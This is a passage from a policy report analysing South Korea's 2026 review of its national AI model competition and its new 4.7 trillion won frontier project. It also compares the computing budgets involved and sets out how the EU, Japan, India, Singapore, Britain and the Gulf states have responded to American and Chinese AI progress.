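The Epoch scale, like Arena's, has no natural zero, so a target set as a percentage of the leader's score means little. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same percentage would put the target three points behind the leader instead of eight. On Arena, the best Chinese model already had 97% of the leader's rating in March.

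The Artificial Analysis index has a meaningful zero, so its scores can be compared as percentages, but its tests change. K3 had exactly 95% of Fable 5's score in July and 88% after the September revisions. An unchanged Korean model as good as K3 would therefore have met the target in July and missed it after the revisions.

In December 2025 the ministry also promised a model among the world's top ten by the second half of 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry itself said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). So Motif had met that goal, at least on that index, when the ministry cut Motif from the competition.

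A target in months, such as matching the best model of six months earlier, would be more stable. The ministry would still have to choose an index, but the starting point of the index's scale would not matter. Harder tests would affect the result only if they changed the models' ranking.

### The review, April to October 2026

Ryu gave the fullest account of the review at a press briefing on 2 October, reported in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이나연, 2026). He said the ministry began to question the project after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and they agreed that Mythos had changed the nature of the competition. The ministry concluded that the existing project was too small a response.

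The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced the change of direction on 20 July, four days after the launch of Kimi K3. Citing K3, he warned that South Korea could become dependent on foreign AI if it did not develop its own. 오 and colleagues report that he also predicted governments would control frontier AI as they do nuclear weapons, and said the country should aim beyond its existing project for a frontier model.

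On 18 August, at the briefing on Motif's removal, Ryu said there was growing agreement on moving away from the competition format. The ministry was considering concentrating its limited chips on one large model instead of dividing them among several teams. Ryu also said the gap between the Korean entries and the world's best models had narrowed since January. Even if the entries had improved considerably, they could still be too far behind for the ministry's new ambitions.

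On 31 August, Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy, called for a reassessment of the project, asking whether it still served its original purpose and how South Korea could join the leading group. Nam notes that Ha used to run the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, one of the two teams the ministry cut in January.

By late September, Korean media were reporting that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation and set up a special company to build a frontier model. Bae wrote on Facebook on 29 September that the competition would continue and that the country should pursue frontier AI as well. He argued that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. The ministry said it had not decided whether to end the project or create the company (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

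Even the briefing on 2 October left reporters confused. That night the ministry clarified that it would choose the final two teams in February 2027 and support them as planned. The new frontier programme, with about 4.7 trillion won of government investment, would run separately.

### What drove the review

Officials mentioned American progress, Chinese progress and the risk of losing access to foreign models. The dates suggest an American model prompted the review. If Ryu is right, the ministry had finished its consultations a month before K3 came out. His account calls for some caution because he was defending a change of plan, but other evidence supports it. In August the ministry was also taking bids to develop a security model billed as a Korean Mythos, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026).

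American progress and the fear of losing access are hard to separate as reasons for the review, because Mythos Preview was both unusually capable and available to only about fifty organisations. The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came too late to have prompted the review, but Ha cited it in August as an example of what could happen again.

Access is also the best argument for a Korean frontier model. If performance were the only concern, Korean companies could buy American models or download K3 for much less than the cost of building an equivalent. The government needs its own model mainly if it expects other countries to restrict theirs or does not want to rely on a foreign developer for improvements.

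Chinese progress seems to have affected the timing and the public argument more than the original decision to review the project. K3 gave Bae a recent example that people had heard of. It may have made a Korean attempt look more realistic, since a company outside the United States had come within about five months of the frontier. But it could equally have been an argument for spending less, because anyone can use K3's weights.

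The competition's results were probably another cause. The three remaining models scored between 31 and 37 on an index where the ministry wanted more than 57, and each team had a small share of the public chips. Bae said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The ministry would have had to deal with these problems even if Anthropic and Moonshot had released nothing that year.

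Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that foreign progress had overtaken the plan. He wrote on 30 September that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

He has a strong case on the pace of progress. DeepSeek's R1 had shaken markets five months before the project launched, and the best American models had been improving quickly since the previous autumn. Ryu says the ministry always saw the frontier as a moving target, and he did use that phrase in January. But if the ministry expected that, it should have planned for more chips or set a less ambitious goal.

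Han's objection is weaker on access. By the time South Korea launched its project in June 2025, the Trump administration had set aside the Biden-era rule on exporting model weights, so the ministry had much less reason to expect Washington to cut off an ally's access to a model already on sale.

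## South Korea's two-track plan for 2027

South Korea will run two national AI programmes in 2027. The existing competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for Korean industry. A separate frontier project will receive about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, more than 20 times the government's original support for the competition. That would pay for a computing cluster comparable to one of China's largest AI data centres. But the first model would probably not be ready until late 2027 or 2028, and by then the leading Chinese models should be far ahead of Kimi K3.

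### The two tracks

The third round of the competition began in September and runs until the end of January. In mid-February the ministry will choose two of the three remaining teams, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이나연, 2026). The ministry planned to give each finalist 1,000 Nvidia chips throughout 2027, and the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, says that plan has not changed.

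The ministry now wants the finalists to develop models for particular industries. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in his September Facebook post that the next goal should be AI that people choose to use at work, not just a few more points on benchmarks. As 서 reported, he also said the ministry should think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to help more developers grow. Chips were scarce when officials designed the competition but are now easier to get.

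| | Existing competition | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Models for industry and public services | A model close to the best Chinese open models |
| Who takes part | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, then two of them | Open to any company, including startups |
| State support | 1,000 chips for each finalist | About 4.7 trillion won of equity |
| Timetable | Finalists in February 2027, support until the end of the year | Start in March 2027 |

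The largest item of frontier funding in the government's September proposal is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). That is 385 million won ($285,000) per processor, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. Another 25 billion won is for training researchers.

The proposal also sets aside 800 billion won for about one trillion tokens of high-quality training data. That is nearly $600 per million tokens, about 12 times what Anthropic charged for text written by Claude Fable 5. At that price, the ministry must expect to buy specialist or licensed material that developers cannot collect from the web. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so the purchase could supplement a model's general training text but not replace it.

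### The budget and the call for applicants

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, 박윤호 (2026) reported in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The frontier money comes from a new Future Response Fund, which was the main point of dispute between the parties. They agreed to create the fund but cut its 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

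The frontier project kept almost all of its proposed funding. The final budget has 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to 박수형 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The difference from the proposed 4.7 trillion could be a small cut or just rounding, since the items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion.

A boom in the chip industry pays for the fund. 김현동 (2026) explains in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* that the government expects tax revenue in 2027 to be 162 trillion won above the ten-year trend and is putting the surplus into the fund. South Korea can therefore afford the project without extra borrowing. But a frontier developer has to keep buying chips, and a fall in chip prices could shrink the surplus before the project needs its second round of funding.

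Ryu said in October that he wanted to open the call for applicants as soon as the Assembly approved the budget and choose the recipients as early as February. The call does not seem to have opened immediately. Neither 박수형's report on 3 December nor *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김동원, 2026), which collects reactions from companies and academics the same day, mentions it. A delay of a few weeks would matter because companies already have little time before February to raise private money and agree on how to work together.

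### Why the state wants a stake

The government takes no equity in the teams it supports through the competition, but it will buy equity through the frontier project. Ryu said this would let the public share in any profits, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Private investors will have to match the state's money. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will also review the finances, according to 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

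The ministry also had a political reason for choosing a new open call and equity instead of grants, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the competition's two finalists. He feared accusations of favouritism because each finalist would have gone from about 1,000 chips to 10,000 or more.

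One option is a special purpose company, which the state and several AI developers would create and own together for this one project. It could put the best engineers and all the chips into a single model. But rivals such as LG and SK Telecom would have to share staff and trade secrets, and agree in advance on who may sell the result. Bae said at the audit that the ministry had not decided whether to create such a company. Ryu had said earlier that the ministry had not yet looked closely at whether to admit foreign investors.

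Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that a company with so much capital could give one group a monopoly, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. If shares were proportional to investment, the state would own just under a third of the company under Park's figures. It would own half if contributions were equal, as Ryu seemed to describe in early October. The state's control over this supposedly strategic asset therefore depends on the ratio of public to private money, which the ministry has not published.

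Park also complained that the ministry would not release the draft budget it had reportedly sent to finance officials on 29 May. Bae replied that the finance officials objected to publication but that lawmakers could read the draft in person. The public therefore has little information, for a project of this size, about how the government arrived at the figure.

### How large a cluster of 10,000 processors is

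Epoch AI counts one Nvidia B200 as about 2.5 H100s, the previous generation of chip. If Vera Rubin processors are two to four times as powerful as the B200, 10,000 of them would equal 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

| Cluster | Approximate capacity in H100s |
|---|---|
| One team in the Korean competition | 2,500 |
| Korean frontier project | 50,000–100,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |
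| Colossus 2, as planned for early 2027 | 1,800,000 |

The frontier project would have 20 to 40 times as much computing power as a team in the competition has now, and about as much as Huawei's whole campus at Horinger. It would have only 3–6% of what SpaceX plans for a single site in early 2027. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, but thinks 5 trillion won from the state plus similar private investment could produce a model close to the best Chinese open ones.

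The comparison with Chinese developers supports him, at least on chips. If the processors last four years, they will cost about $700 million a year. Z.ai spent less than a third of that, $216 million, on research compute in the year to mid-2025, and later built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Chinese budgets have probably grown a lot since then, and Z.ai has years of experience that a new Korean company would lack.

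The cluster should be large enough to train a big model. DeepSeek needed 2.788 million hours of chip time to train V3. Ten thousand processors could supply that in 12 days, even if they were no faster than DeepSeek's. A current flagship model takes more training than V3, but would probably need only weeks of the cluster's time, leaving most of the year for experiments. The competition's teams have had far less capacity for experiments, and Ryu says 1,000 chips per team is too few to keep up with frontier models.

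The ministry still has to get the processors and install them. The plan also leaves South Korea dependent on an American company for chips and on the US government's permission to export them. A Korean model would protect the country from another order like the one that cut off Fable 5, but not from new restrictions on the chips needed to train later Korean models.

### How far Chinese models will have moved

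The best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3. The table projects future scores at the same pace, starting from K3's 157.

| Date | Stage of the Korean project | Best Chinese score at the past pace |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Bae announces the change of direction | 157 |
| March 2027 | Start of development | 165 |
| September 2027 | Six months of work | 171 |
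| March 2028 | One year of work | 177 |

Six months would be fast for a new organisation, which could easily need a year to hire people, install a cluster and train a large model. Motif Technologies built Motif 3 in five months, but it already had a team and the model was much smaller. To match the leading Chinese models in March 2028, the new organisation's model would have to score about 177, above Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174. A model as good as K3 would be 20 months behind the Chinese frontier by then.

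Korean developers would also have to improve faster than anyone has managed for long. Motif 3 is probably about as capable as GPT-5, which scores 150. Going from 150 in August 2026 to 177 in March 2028 would require gaining 17 points a year, while the American frontier gains 14. This is not impossible, because a follower that gets a much bigger cluster can make a single large jump more easily than a leader can. But Motif's team is no longer in the competition, and the three remaining teams would start from a lower level.

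This is a projection from a short trend, and a chip shortage could slow Chinese developers. They could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. The best Chinese open model would then be an easier target, but South Korea would have a greater need for its own model.

Officials describe the target differently. Ryu spoke of getting close to the top Chinese open models, whereas 박종진 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, reported that the government aimed to surpass the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither version has a date. If Chinese models keep improving at their past pace, the Korean model will have to score six points higher for every six months of delay.

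### The dispute over two tracks

Bae argues for keeping both programmes because they do different jobs. He told the Assembly in early October that the competition should spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier project should deal with cyber threats and problems that people have not yet been able to solve. He also argues that countries without frontier AI will fall much further behind those that have it. He can point to some success, since Stanford's annual AI survey counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, third behind the United States and China.

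Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the division will last. Once a Korean frontier model exists, he expects companies and public bodies to choose it over the competition's models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes him wondering whether the government needs to continue the competition "just to comply with the policy". He thinks concentrating resources on the frontier project could work better.

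His prediction is plausible for difficult work such as research or complex programming. But for routine work, many customers already choose cheap models over the best ones, and a hospital that wants to summarise records on its own computers cannot easily run a model the size of K3. Ending the competition would free few chips, because the finalists' 2,000 B200s would add only 5–10% to the frontier cluster. The stronger reason to end it would be to free skilled engineers, who are harder to get than chips.

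Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, wants the government to start by saying what the frontier model should achieve and how long it will take. He pointed out that the competition also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He suggested upgrading existing models where possible and not paying twice for the same datasets.

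Choi's criticism is harder to answer. Ryu has dropped the 95% target for the new project, calling it vague, and says he is discussing a more specific goal with experts. But companies would have to bid and investors commit money before they could judge whether the goal was realistic. A target stated as the number of months behind the best Chinese open model, with a release date, would avoid repeating the problem.

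The competition's teams are more immediately worried that the rules keep changing. The ministry planned to open the frontier call in December, two months before it chooses the competition's finalists. An industry figure who had judged the competition told 이나연 that this order was bound to confuse the companies. Teams have to decide whether to bid for the larger prize before they know whether they will win the smaller one, or what winning would be worth.

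Ryu has said that finalists may choose between joining the frontier project and developing their models for industry, but that they will not get a place in the frontier project automatically. At the October briefing he was still considering whether to support them in 2027 exactly as promised. He wants to respect their expectations, perhaps by giving them some priority, but not if that distorts how the state uses its money. That principle is reasonable, but companies cannot plan around it. In *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained in mid-October that businesses still could not tell what they stood to gain.

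Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its chip allocation rules early and to reserve some chips for startups and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the technology university KAIST, asked officials not to neglect young researchers in the rush to catch up.

### What Korean developers build on now

Bae conceded in September that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models. A report by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea gives an idea of how many developers do. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, counted the derivative models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, between January and August 2026. Developers make derivatives by training an existing model further or otherwise adapting it.

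*Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that 49.3% of 1,845 derivative models were built on a Chinese model, 35.9% on an American one and 14.9% on a Korean one. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. The American share was 79.5% in 2023, so most of the Chinese gain came from the American share.

| Base model | Developer | Share of Korean derivatives |
|---|---|---|
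| Qwen | Alibaba | 46.8% |
| Gemma | Google | 14.7% |
| Llama | Meta | 13.8% |
| Exaone | LG AI Research | 9.3% |
| Kanana | Kakao | 2.7% |

Almost all of this dependence is on one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models account for 864 of the roughly 910 derivatives with a Chinese base, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and others share the rest. Qwen comes in many sizes, including small ones, and supports 119 languages. An industry official told Lee (2026) that Korean developers use such models for lightweight experiments and everyday development (*Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*).

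A frontier model would therefore not reduce this dependence by itself. A developer who wants to adapt a small Qwen model on a single machine has no use for a Korean rival to Kimi K3. The frontier company could help by distilling its large model into small ones and publishing their weights. Until it does, the models from the competition are the more direct substitute, which is a better argument for keeping the competition than the ones officials have given.

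The count gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that a bank uses every day, and it leaves out companies that run Qwen unchanged or pay for Claude or GPT. But it is good evidence of which models Korean developers choose first.

Chinese models are attractive partly because of their price. The report found that their output cost about one thirty-fourth as much as that of comparable top models, though the difference narrowed to about fourfold when running a full set of benchmark tests. An official at one company said it mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic. Korean models will have to compete on running costs as well as quality.

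In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized companies for the same report, 80.2% named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. That risk is greatest when a company sends data to a Chinese developer's own service, and much smaller when it runs the weights itself. The industry official worried more about sanctions or sudden licence changes, which could disrupt businesses that had built their services on one country's models.

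Korean models will help only if people use them. Ko argues that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because young companies struggle to win contracts without a track record. He wants public bodies to buy commercial services instead of developing their own chatbots.

### Cyber defence, public services and the military

The government has a separate project for cyber defence. Bae announced it on 16 July, after the American order on Mythos 5 had shown the risk of relying on foreign models to protect Korean networks. The government planned to train existing Korean models on security data and have a specialised model by the end of 2026 (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*).

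In September the ministry chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud over a rival group led by SK Telecom. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the consortium will get up to 256 B200 chips for ten months, which run well into 2027. A model delivered in 2026 would therefore be an early version at best.

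The ministry removed Naver Cloud from the main competition in January for using components of Alibaba's Qwen. It would be wise to check the security model for foreign parts before government networks depend on it, though Naver Cloud's removal does not mean the model will contain any.

A specialised model could be useful for Korean software and rules, but it is unlikely to match a general-purpose model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. The consortium's chips amount to about 1% of the planned frontier cluster. If South Korea wants a defensive model that strong, it will probably have to wait for the frontier project or rely on someone else's model.

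For the public, the ministry is funding AI for Everyone, which will offer a chatbot and agents for public services, all built on Korean models. In August it chose three consortia to run the service, led by Kakao and the mobile operators SK Telecom and KT. The 2027 proposal gave the service 250 billion won, including rent for about 2,000 B200 chips. Officials say that is enough for 10 million users a day. The service would give Korean developers many users and an early indication of whether people like their models.

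South Korea also relies on the United States militarily. In a war, an American general would command the combined American and South Korean forces, and Seoul has long wanted to take over that role. In a Korea Times roundtable published in November, experts warned that the government should consider gaps in military technology before it does. Nam (2026), in *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*, reports that they cited Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir. Maven had helped American forces find, rank and attack over 1,000 targets within a day of the start of the war with Iran.

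The frontier project would close only part of that gap. Ryu calls the planned model a national security asset, but a system like Maven also needs satellite images, sensor data and links to weapons. The army would then need years to test it and train people to use it. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, estimated at the roundtable that the United States has 50% of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China has 40%, and the countries that each claim to be third share the remaining 10%.

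## How Europe, Japan and other governments have responded

Since January 2025, most governments outside the United States and China have done more than one of the following: build their own models, adapt Chinese open-weight ones, negotiate access to American models and chips, or restrict Chinese services. The European Union and Japan have promised the most money to build models. Few of these policies began as a response to Chinese progress. Officials more often cite dependence on foreign, mostly American, suppliers, and much of the planning began before Kimi K3 or the June order on Fable 5.

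### Building: the European Union

The EU's main project is to build AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, invited bids for seven sites on 30 July 2026. It offered €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Four of the sites would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and the other three at least 100,000 each.

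Little of the promised €10 billion in public money is certain. The think tank Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, bringing the total to about €2 billion. Most of the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. The EU and its member states will spend the money on computing time at the finished sites, so investors will have guaranteed customers but will have to raise most of the construction costs.

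The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has already slipped. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), a release from the EU's joint supercomputing body, set a deadline of 12 November for bids. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October the Commission, having received no bids, moved the deadline to 3 December. That may not mean much, since companies often submit large bids at the last minute. The second delay is more significant. On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit their share of the money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

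The original plan was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. With the later deadline, some sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. But on 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, said Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). By his estimate, Europe has until May 2028 at the latest.

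Snabe, a former chairman of Siemens, had planned to present his blueprint in March but brought it forward because AI was advancing so quickly. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists ten initiatives, including one to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The Commission has agreed only to review them. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the 15% figure in September.

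In November 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Reaching 15% would give Europe about the share China had then, and Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier with that share. But capacity is growing elsewhere too, and if the world total quadruples by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold to reach 15%.

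Chips would not be enough either. Chinese developers had years of experience and several strong teams before K3. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, has not kept pace with American or Chinese rivals. The gigafactories will rent computing time to many customers, and the plan does not guarantee that any customer will train a frontier model. South Korea had a similar problem when it divided its chips among several teams.

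The hardware will also be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, following a trade deal with the United States (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). Even if Europe keeps its models and data under its own law, it could still need US permission to replace its chips. Brookings (2026) argues more generally that no country can separate itself entirely from the cross-border supply chains, research and data that AI depends on.

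European officials cite foreign restrictions, but they had begun planning before the most striking one, the order on Fable 5. The Commission set out its reasons on 3 June 2026, nine days before that order. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) begins with the EU's reliance on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its digital products and services, and warns that other countries increasingly use such dependence as a weapon. It also criticises "unjustified or wide-ranging export controls". According to The National's *Making our own choices* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that Europe could not depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and power grids.

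The gigafactories are older still, so K3 cannot have prompted them. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 and that September called European AI "essential for our future independence", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Chinese progress is still part of the background, because the Commission says it wants to close the gap with both the United States and China.

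### Building: Japan

Japan is funding a single national developer, Noetra, which launched on 16 July 2026, the same day as K3. Its 44 investors include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The government has promised up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion in the fiscal year that began in April (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). Officials will review Noetra's progress every year before releasing more money (李, *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*).

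Annual reviews protect taxpayers better than a single large payment would, but they could push Noetra towards work it can demonstrate each year. South Korea's competition had the same problem, because teams had to prepare for an evaluation every few months.

Noetra wants to build a model for "physical AI", meaning robots, vehicles and factory machines, rather than compete directly with Claude or Kimi. Japanese manufacturers have records of how parts wear, heat up and vibrate, which foreign developers cannot collect from the web. Noetra plans to release a first model by March 2027 and then add the ability to handle images, video and sound. By 2030 it wants a system that can predict events in the physical world. Japan's government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, partly to make up for a shrinking workforce.

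Building models to run machines is a more realistic aim for Japan than matching the best general-purpose models, because Japanese companies make about half the world's industrial robots. But these models will be of limited use to a bank, or to a ministry that wants to find flaws in its software, so Japan will still need other models, foreign or domestic, for that work.

The project also depends on American hardware, and IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the result "a sovereignty built on dependence". Japan plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

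Japan is creating demand for domestic models as well as paying to develop one. Its Digital Agency has begun testing three of them on the government's internal AI service: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* says the aims include providing steady demand through government purchases and improving the models with feedback from officials. "Domestic" is used more loosely here than in South Korea's competition, since Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere, using Cohere's technology.

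Japanese officials treat reliance on foreign AI as a matter of economic security and argue that continuing it would weaken the economy (商傳媒's *日本斥資兆元啟動國產AI計畫* (2026)). Noetra's president promised a "third option" alongside American and Chinese AI. Both arguments concern dependence on the two countries more than the gap between them. The industry ministry announced the first payment on 30 June, soon after the order on Fable 5, but a project of that size must have been in preparation long before the order.

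### Building: India

India is the clearest case of a government reacting to Chinese progress. On 30 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek's R1 caused Nvidia's shares to fall sharply, information technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would build its own foundation model. He compared the computing power available to Indian developers with what DeepSeek had used. He had apparently concluded from R1 that a country could build a capable model even if it could not match American spending.

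The money came from the IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet had already approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. DeepSeek therefore affected what the government did with the programme and how quickly, but not the decision to create it.

In April 2025 the Indian government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The larger one has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters as K3. Sarvam concentrated on Indian languages and on speech, which many Indians find easier to use than text. A small model can be useful in these areas even if it is well behind the frontier.

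### How much computing the plans would buy

The table gives the sizes of the planned clusters in H100 equivalents, again assuming that a Rubin chip will be two to four times as powerful as a B200. The European range is wide because bidders have not yet chosen their chips.

| Project | Chips | Approximate capacity in H100s | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, seven gigafactories | At least 600,000 | 1.5–6 million | From 2028 |
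| Japan, Noetra | 27,500 | 140,000–275,000 | 2028 |
| South Korea, frontier project | 10,000 | 50,000–100,000 | 2027 |
| India, Sarvam AI | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2025 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | – | 1.8 million | Early 2027 |

At the lower estimate, the seven European sites combined would have less capacity than SpaceX expects to have at one site more than a year earlier. Even at the upper estimate, they would fall well short of 15% of the world's capacity in 2030. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, and the company will presumably sell far more in the following years. To meet Snabe's target, Europe would need a lot of private building in addition to the gigafactories. That will be difficult while electricity costs two or three times as much in Europe as in the United States and China, as a Commission report presented in June found.

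The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, thinks that medium-sized economies could develop competitive frontier models if they pooled their chips, staff and data. The figures support this for chips, but sharing engineers and agreeing on who controls the finished model would be harder.

### Adapting Chinese models: Singapore

Singapore started with a much smaller budget. In December 2023 it announced a S$70 million (about $52 million) programme to develop language models for Southeast Asia, where people speak many languages that American developers had largely neglected. The models, called SEA-LION, are built by the national programme AI Singapore.

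AI Singapore based earlier versions of its language model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, after training it further on more than 100 billion tokens of text in Southeast Asian languages. It continued to offer a Gemma version released a few months earlier, so news reports exaggerated when they presented the change as Singapore dropping American models for Chinese ones.

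AI Singapore chose Qwen more for its language abilities than for geopolitical reasons. Qwen already handled Indonesian, Malay and Thai fairly well, and the model was small enough to run on a good laptop when compressed. AI Singapore did not cite American restrictions or the narrowing gap at the frontier, but Chinese progress still mattered because it had made Qwen the better starting point.

Singapore has taken a sensible precaution by building on several developers' models. Its most valuable assets are its regional training data and SEA-HELM, its set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, and it can use both with the next base model, whoever makes it. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore would lose future improvements to Qwen but little of its own work.

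The United Arab Emirates has also used Qwen. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. G42 was negotiating for American chips at the time, so a government does not have to rely on one country for all its technology.

### Securing American access: Britain and the Gulf

Britain has relied mainly on agreements with American companies. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, covering the use of AI in public services and cooperation on safety. In September 2025 it signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment. The government has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies.

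Officials said mostly that these agreements would help the economy grow and improve public services. They did not present the agreements as a response to Chinese models, and all three predate the American order of June 2026.

That order exposed a weakness in the approach, because Britain lost access to Fable 5 even though it had helped test the model. A memorandum with Anthropic cannot oblige the American government to let the company export. The agreement may still be useful, since a government that helps test models is likely to learn of dangerous capabilities earlier and has people to call when something goes wrong.

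American restrictions plainly drove the response of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, began removing Chinese equipment to reassure the Americans. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

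During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It took until November for the US Commerce Department to authorise chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets security and reporting requirements. Counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, that is about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's whole campus at Horinger.

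The Gulf states therefore obtained through one authorisation the kind of chip supply that South Korea is spending years and trillions of won to assemble. They have money, land and cheap energy, but they remain exposed to a change in US policy. Neither country has yet used its chips to build a model that competes with the best Chinese ones.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Most acted against the company's app and online service.

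| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
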